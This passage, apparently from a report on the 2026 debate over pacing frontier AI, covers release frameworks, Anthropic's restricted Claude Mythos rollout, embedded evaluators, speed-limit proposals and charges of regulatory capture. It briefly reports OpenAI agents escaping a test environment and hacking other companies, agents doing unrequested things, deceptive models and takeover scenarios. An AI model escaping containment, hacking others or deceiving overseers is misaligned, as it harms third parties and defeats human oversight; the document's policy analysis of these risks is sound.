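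5. The company releases the model in stages, perhaps to its own staff, then to partners it has vetted, and then to everyone.
6. It monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents to the authorities and to other developers.
7. It corrects what went wrong by repairing a safeguard, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and revises its tests and thresholds.

Most models never get near a threshold, so in principle the company can release them without delay. Supporters therefore say the method need not slow progress much, because the burden falls on the few models that seem dangerous.

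The method depends heavily on the tests. A company that fails to find a dangerous ability will not add the safeguards for it. A test can also exaggerate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised experiments on whether AI can manipulate people, where participants could lose at most a £20 bonus and the money went to charity. People who give £20 to a good cause under mild pressure may still refuse to do something dangerous.

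The last three steps also work only if the company still controls the model, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has to get the earlier steps right the first time. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model often cannot detect misuse, even a good framework will miss some of it. The company then also has to rely on email filters, laboratory suppliers and other defences it does not run.

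### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities it believed could reshape cybersecurity. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could look for and repair flaws in important software. It did not release the model to the public. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) described this as a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models, and noted that Anthropic was providing $100 million in usage credits.

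Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted the model to security researchers because the software industry needed time to prepare, and Willison (2026) accepted that reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A flaw is most dangerous when attackers know about it and defenders do not, so giving defenders the tool first makes sense.

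Some people doubted the claims, since calling a product too dangerous to sell can also attract customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez faire on AI, yes to a light touch* answered that the firms in Project Glasswing seemed to think the danger was real. This is decent evidence, though those firms also got early access to a valuable tool.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a companion model, Claude Mythos 5, has some of those safeguards lifted for trusted partners. A defender testing a network asks for much the same help as someone breaking into it, so Anthropic tells them apart by checking who they are as well as what they type. Its programme for security teams now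 has three tiers of access, and teams apply for the one that suits their work. Existing members of Project Glasswing all move into the Specialized Access tier.

The US government banned worldwide access to Mythos and, fearing similar risks, barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June, according to *Lawfare*. Officials may have imposed the ban because they distrusted the safeguards of Mythos's developer, or only because they had no settled way to judge them. *Lawfare* urged the government to hire more technical experts and standardise how it evaluates models.

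The episode is a good example of how a safety framework is meant to work, because Anthropic found a dangerous ability, restricted access, added safeguards and then released a similar model widely. The public waited nine weeks, which is a reasonable delay if defenders used the time well. But a delay of a few months only helps against dangers that people can fix in that time, such as software flaws. Protecting people against a new virus takes longer.

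Narayanan and Kapoor were wary of going much further than this. In a May 2026 follow-up essay, AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they conceded that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to attackers, who can cause harm without first reorganising a company. They still preferred to strengthen society's defences, because other developers match the best models within months and governments would need ever harsher controls to keep dangerous abilities scarce. They thought testing before release could be worthwhile if it gave defenders time, but they were more suspicious of restrictions that governments impose before any harm has happened, that fall on toolmakers and not on criminals, or that bypass normal lawmaking. The ban on Mythos fits at least the first two descriptions.

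### Who would enforce it

A company can write a good framework and then ignore it, so supporters of responsible development have to say who would make the company follow it, and their answers are very different.

Zuckerberg and Huang would rely on the market. That September, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had pointed to the "significant liability" AI companies face, meaning that they may have to pay for harm they cause. Huang said that each company should pace itself until it is confident it has something the market would appreciate. He said of innovation and safety, "You can definitely have both at the same time." The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* agreed that the labs would not ruin themselves by releasing products that would bring too many lawsuits.

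The history of self-driving cars partly supports this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that Waymo, known for its caution, became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise fell behind and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety was part of the reason. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the outcome depended on a regulator as well as the market.

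Zuckerberg and Huang's case is reasonable for ordinary faulty products but weak for catastrophes. Markets work less well when customers cannot tell which product is safe, or when the harm falls on someone else. Steamboat companies and meatpackers once competed by cutting corners until governments stepped in. Courts would also struggle to deal with a catastrophe. If an AI system helped to kill a million people, the damages would far exceed what any company could pay, and once a company is bankrupt, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing extra. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* compared the situation to offering private companies a trillion-dollar prize for building the first nuclear bomb, with no safety rules.

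Earlier in 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI that would develop testing methods and run tests in areas that matter to national security. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He thought the AI industry would probably have to fund the body so that it could afford top experts and enough computing power. Industry funding would help with hiring, since governments struggle to match the labs' salaries, but the body might go easy on the companies that pay for it. Musk suggested a more adversarial system, in which competitors would get a week or two to examine each new model. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate.

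OpenAI wants the state to set national requirements, including common tests, independent assessment and rules for reporting incidents. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said more generally that companies will invest in safety once they understand that "their products have to be safe before they can advance". Others accept a role for government but want to keep it small. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, would leave most "boring AI" alone, reserve intervention for proven risks at the frontier and give laws an expiry date so that legislators have to check whether the laws work. Requiring proof is a problem for some of the risks in this debate, because they would be proven only when the catastrophe happened.

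State enforcement need not be hostile to growth. The Free Press Journal reported that at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, senior Chinese AI figures rejected Amodei and Altman's calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "Development is paramount" and that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. But he would restrict systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These are roughly the systems that Bostrom and Russell fear, so he disagrees with them more about how soon such systems will arrive than about which ones to forbid.

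Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation. He called AI an engineering system that people built, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and urged governments to make incident reporting mandatory. He also wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident, so they could put into practice their new system for notifying each other of incidents.

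Aviation is probably the best precedent for responsible development. Flying became extremely safe while airlines carried more and more people. But this safety involved delays, because regulators usually take years to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes. Investigators could usually find the wreckage and work out what had gone wrong, and everyone else had survived to apply the lesson.

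Brian Jackson (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the value of AI to a country depends on how much of its benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI recklessly could lead the race for a while and still gain less than a more careful one.

### Three assumptions

Learning from failures, as aviation does, works for AI only if people can see the failures, recover from them, and respond faster than they develop. Each condition plausibly holds for most failures, and the dispute is about the exceptions.

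Developers do find many failures. According to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), by late September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for, and OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July. This shows that monitoring works to some extent, but nobody can count the episodes it missed. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion at the Hong Kong forum, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. Predicting this would be even harder if the model were deceptive.

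Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers have an advantage over any deceptive system because they can look inside it and use other AI systems to help detect the deception. Swoboda and colleagues caution that methods for looking inside models sometimes produce convincing but wrong explanations. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting access to a company, might catch some of what its staff overlook.

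The assumption that people can always recover is harder to defend, because they would probably get no second attempt if a superintelligence took control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this risk is speculative, meaning that it may turn out to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until astronomers measured its path more precisely. They would therefore fund research into whether the risk is real, and meanwhile make society more resilient to shocks of every kind.

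Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a good argument for research, but it does not show that people can wait for the results. A possible impact was years away, and studying the asteroid did not bring it closer. AI companies are building the systems they are trying to measure, and they may finish before anyone knows how dangerous those systems are.

The third assumption matters most to the choice between careful development and a slowdown. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) described a widespread view that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, and could then compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Courts, standards bodies and legislatures take years to act. If this view is right, most of the institutions that Brown and Duguid counted on would respond to each problem long after the next had arrived.

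Narayanan replied in September 2026 that automating research tasks is not the same as speeding up progress. AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, which slows progress but also keeps people in control. The evidence from software is encouraging, but writing programs for customers may be a poor guide to improving the AI system that writes them.

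He made an important exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. In a July talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he had defended his framework "unless and until" something like this causes a sudden break with the past. In September he wrote that human control could fail if the process ran with no people involved, and that it was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Amodei, who thinks the danger is much closer, has proposed a legal speed limit on the same process.

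## The argument that AI companies should slow down

Most of the people who signed the 2023 call for a pause worked outside the leading AI companies, and the heads of those companies did not sign it. In 2026 researchers inside the companies began asking for something similar, and by September several of the heads agreed with them. They want pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. They mostly accept the tests, safeguards and standards that make up responsible development, but they think AI is now improving too fast for anyone to apply them properly.

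### From June to September 2026

The sequence began on 4 June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company used public benchmarks and its own previously unreleased figures to show that AI was already speeding up its own development. It expected that, with enough computing power, this trend would lead to a system that could design and build its successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point and did not think this was inevitable, but it warned that most institutions might not be ready in time.

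Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" only for that end point. Amodei later used the term for the partial automation already under way, and called the end point "full" recursive self-improvement. The distinction is worth keeping because only the partial kind exists.

Scientific American reported that Anthropic wanted companies and governments to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, but Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone. It wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The Council's article also predicted that self-improving AI would cut the time between models from months to seconds. This seems unlikely, because training a large model takes weeks or months even after its design is finished.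 But Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and even a new model every few weeks would be too fast for them.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face. Altman said afterwards that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

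A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They wanted companies and governments to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

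The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start another company. Willison (2026) gave a later count of 1,324. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on an early count by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026), which put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because they use staff numbers from LinkedIn, and people who did not sign on the first day were not necessarily opposed. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 withheld their names, some perhaps because they feared that signing would harm their careers.

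Pachocki soon went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. Sloan (2026) quoted him in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September and thought a consensus was forming even at the top of the industry.

Around the same time, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Alberto credited the resignation with making AI safety a mainstream concern. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared Coxon's views with the essay Amodei published soon afterwards and found that they agreed about the danger. The difference was that Amodei did not promise Anthropic would slow down alone.

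### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, though he expects a great deal from AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He therefore accepts that delay has a downside.

Two things had persuaded him that the usual precautions were no longer enough. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is a guess, and it should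 be clear by September 2027 how accurate it was.

He argued that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thought that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

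Amodei is probably right about the laboratory work. But the people who asked for a pause in 2023 wanted to use it to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check, and that work did not require misbehaving models. Amodei's plan also begins with outside evaluators and common standards. If the industry had started on both three years earlier, it might need less of a slowdown now.

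The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists four ways Amodei would use the time gained by slowing down: "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. A lack of operational excellence can be dangerous. According to Infobae, Amodei blamed some of Anthropic's own incidents partly on a failure to filter out broken training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. With more time, staff could find and remove more of these environments. Interpretability is further behind, and Amodei admitted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models.

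How much an extra year or two would help depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If most failures come from haste and carelessness, careful engineers with more time will prevent many of them. If the solution needs an idea nobody has had yet, two more years may not produce it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Amodei has to believe that care and moderate caution are enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI itself.

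The best argument for keeping up the pace is that people need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Pachocki considered this argument and said it must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders mainly need to get each new model before attackers do, as Anthropic arranged with Claude Mythos Preview, and that does not require models to improve as fast as possible.

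Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that the other side complies.

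The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reported that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The level below the full pause is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought this was only just possible, and compared it to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

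### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. According to Infobae, Amodei wanted the evaluators to have desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. He named METR, which tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. The evaluators could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editing. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Some banks already have government supervisors working among their staff in this way.

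Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators could also examine how a company trains a model, whereas most outside testers see only the finished product. Such access matters for a slowdown because a company has few other ways to convince its rivals that it is keeping a promise to hold back.

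Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Her worry is reasonable, because evaluators who rely on a company for access have a reason not to upset it, and they may come to share its staff's views after years of working beside them. Bank supervisors face the same temptation, but they answer to a government that can punish the bank. Anthropic invited its evaluators in, and without a law to protect them, it could presumably ask them to leave.

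By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz thought the original commitment was excellent, but wrote that the labs were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious weakness because the training methods that evaluators most need to see may be the ones companies most want to keep secret.

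### What the other company heads agreed to

Within two days of the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI had all backed Amodei, though they did not all back the same thing.

Altman went furthest. He agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators too. But in July he had wanted time for society to prepare, whereas Amodei mainly wanted time for alignment research, so they could later disagree about when it was safe to speed up again.

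They also differed over competition law. Amodei wanted the US government to grant an antitrust exemption, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. Companies can probably warn one another about incidents at little legal risk, but an agreement on how fast each may improve its models looks much more like a cartel.

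Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan. The reviews by competitors that Musk proposed and Hassabis's standards body could each work alongside Amodei's evaluators, but they would give different people the power to judge a model.

Microsoft was more guarded. Nadella welcomed more careful pacing but did not want a handful of firms to control AI, which could happen if those firms write the standards. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also had reservations. Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown.

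Supporting the idea required little of anyone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This did not necessarily contradict Hassabis's support, because Amodei's version of pacing allows companies to keep training and releasing models as long as they take enough time to make them safe. But "enough time" was too vague for anyone to tell whether Google was complying.

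### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published something more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes in some detail:

- Risk assessment: a company assesses the dangers of training a powerful model and using it internally, as well as the dangers of releasing it.
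- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models.
- Embedded evaluators: outside assessors get employee-like access to the companies.
- A speed limit: a company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- Pacing: the authorities can stop a company from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability if its safety measures have not improved to match.

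The first principle would cover a model that helps build its successor before going on sale, which laws about products on the market would miss.

Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. If AI halved the time needed to build each new generation, starting from six months, the next would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and any number of generations would fit into a single year. If a company had to wait 90 days after each one, the waiting alone would take almost two and a half years for ten generations. But the rule limits only how often AI can improve its successors, not how much, so a single large jump could still take people by surprise. Tests under the fifth principle might catch such a jump if they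 were good enough.

Anthropic also took some steps by itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research may continue. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. These steps go beyond what Anthropic had promised to do alone in September, when Infobae could fairly say that it had promised only to let others watch it.

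Amodei wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz had recently criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, for overriding so much state law.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their essay a few hours later. As Reece (2026) put it in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei was more worried about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman were more worried about how much smarter than people it should become. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore wanted an upper limit on AI's abilities, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's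 control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, and first of all that people could still monitor what the model does. To help set the thresholds, Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model consistently gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it one in five, for a perplexity of 5. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest equivalent to an IQ score for models, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported, and promised to publish its own figures.

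Perplexity is a questionable measure of how far AI has surpassed people, because language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, even when they were much worse at nearly everything else. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that Pachocki himself had admitted the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Amodei's proposal is stronger on these points, because he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to do the testing, with a law to back them up.

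### People who want development to stop

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that slowing down is not enough. After the September essay, he compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, when the only safe choice was to stop the car. After the November essay, he thought the proposed speed was closer to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumed that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to become critically capable, an assumption he called optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei said he wanted.

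The comparison suits someone who thinks the edge could be anywhere. Amodei believes tests give him some idea of where it is, and that he can stop in time. Häggström's arithmetic is harder to answer, although it applies only to the voluntary wait, which Amodei called a first small step. Six waits of 90 days would take about a year and a half.

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence outright, and Casar wrote on the evening Amodei's second essay was published that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would leave most current uses of AI alone, but lawmakers would have to define the forbidden system before anyone had built it.

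Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replied that the first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join, and asked whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. This is a fair question, because if Amodei would refuse even a worldwide pause, China is not his main objection. Mowshowitz also complained, fairly, that Amodei had not explained why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

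### If one company slows down alone

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had hurt its competitive position by suspending training of its most capable models in September. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

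Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. If that is right, promises to slow down mean little unless somebody enforces them. But a company head who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone may prefer to slow down as long as the others do too. That person needs reassurance that rivals are keeping their word, which good evaluators could provide.

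Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled an AI race between two players, in work summarised by The New Indian Express. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In the first case both players pause, and in the second both race. In the third, both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the other player races to catch up. American labs that call for common standards seem to think they are in the third case with one another, but many Americans fear that their country is in the fourth with China.

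Amodei's first answer is to set an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI admitted evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for this. But, as Mowshowitz noted, the method works best for the company in front. Anthropic therefore has to race towards superintelligence to keep its influence, which encourages others to do the same.

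Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubted that good examples of restraint would be enough to slow AI companies down. Biologists restrained themselves after the 1975 Asilomar conference, but commercial rivals rarely do. Boeing, for example, hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, suggested a stricter test of sincerity in June. He argued that a lab that wants a slowdown and has the best model should not use it for frontier research but should let everyone else have it. He reasoned that the frontier would then stop moving and power would not concentrate in one company (quoted in Willison, 2026). This works only if whichever lab takes the lead next accepts the same rule. Otherwise the most scrupulous lab gives its best model to its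 competitors, who use it to overtake. During its 14-day wait, Anthropic follows the first half of Howard's rule.

A law would bind all the companies, so they would not have to trust one another, but an American law would not bind Chinese labs. A law would also give officials a great deal of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI without discussing how to align the regulators who could shut it down.

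On China, Amodei proposes protecting the American lead and then using some of it to move more cautiously. He would block exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres from China, guard model weights more closely and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A lead of 6 to 12 months would cover two to four 90-day waits if a lab made no progress while waiting. In practice, the lab would lose less of its lead because its staff could keep working with older models.

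The New Indian Express pointed out a problem with this approach. In the Leuven model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply does not change its view. Yet Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. Export controls may still limit how much China could gain by sprinting, but they also strengthen China's suspicion that the slowdown is an American plan to hold it back. Evidence of what AI agents have done might be more persuasive, and the two countries already have a hotline for reporting incidents.

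Governments may also become more willing to cooperate. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that nobody should rule out an extraordinary international effort. But even willing governments would have to verify each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count the missiles that SALT limited. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. AI development would also be hard to monitor, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

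Negotiators could follow the 1963 precedent and limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and data centres. But Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs. To limit AI self-improvement directly, China and the United States would probably have to admit inspectors to their leading labs. American companies are still arguing about how much to show evaluators they have invited.

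## The charge that the warnings serve the companies and distract from present harm

Many people responded to the calls for a slowdown by asking what the companies would gain from one. Critics make three charges, often in the same breath:

- Advertising: a company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors how powerful it is.
- Regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage: fear of AI produces rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
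- Distraction: talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

The two charges need different evidence, because warnings could distract lawmakers even if no company profited from them. A company could also profit from a warning that is true.

### Danger as a selling point

Shortly before Amodei's September 2026 essay, Jensen Huang told a conference in San Francisco that AI labs were stressing security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. The Indian Express quoted him as asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", although he had signed the extinction statement himself.

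The case against Anthropic rests largely on timing. In late May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and on 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, which argued that the world should be able to slow AI down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argued that the report's figures also worked as a sales pitch. According to those figures, Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software, and the company's engineers added about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) also noted the timing, and that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

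The report's release shortly before Anthropic's share sale is weak evidence that it was meant to help the sale, because a company that regularly warns about AI will have issued a warning recently whenever it sells shares. In March, Anthropic had set up the institute that published the report, and in early May its co-founder Jack Clark had said that AI had about a 60% chance of achieving recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028.

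Calling a product dangerous is also a risky way to sell it, because a government may agree and restrict it. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models that June, the company protested that the ability that worried officials was widely available in other models, including one of OpenAI's. That may well have been true, but the restriction also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to describe its models as ordinary.

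The Fudan researchers also counted Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon as brand-building. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic said this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. If giving up billions counts as marketing just as making money does, nothing a company does could count against the charge. Still, the quarrel was about military uses, so it is weak evidence of whether Amodei means what he says about losing control of AI.

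Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, made a more useful objection, which readers can check without knowing anyone's motives. He called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because its evidence concerned coding tools that people supervise, not AI that designs its own successor. Marcus was right about the evidence, though Anthropic had said in the report that AI had not yet reached that point.

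### Rules that only large companies can meet

The economist George Stigler explained how an industry can capture its regulators without bribing anyone. According to Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets*, his theory is that a producer knows exactly what a rule is worth to it and can afford a lobbyist, while each consumer loses too little to notice. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that lawmakers who lack expertise in AI turn for help to the firms they want to regulate.

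Much of the harm to smaller companies comes from fixed costs. A safety audit that costs $5 million a year would barely affect a lab with $10 billion in revenue, but it could put a start-up out of business. Ng had made a similar charge in 2023, and that October LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture regulation. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the labs that wanted to coordinate "a cartel by any other name".

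David Sacks had been making the charge against Anthropic since 2025, and he expanded it the day after Amodei's essay in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He thought they had good business reasons to do it, because they could face huge liability for a damaging cyberattack and customers prefer predictable products. He wrote that they would earn goodwill if they slowed down without demanding new rules in return, and that otherwise he would conclude their aim had been regulatory capture all along, or an "election-season psyop".

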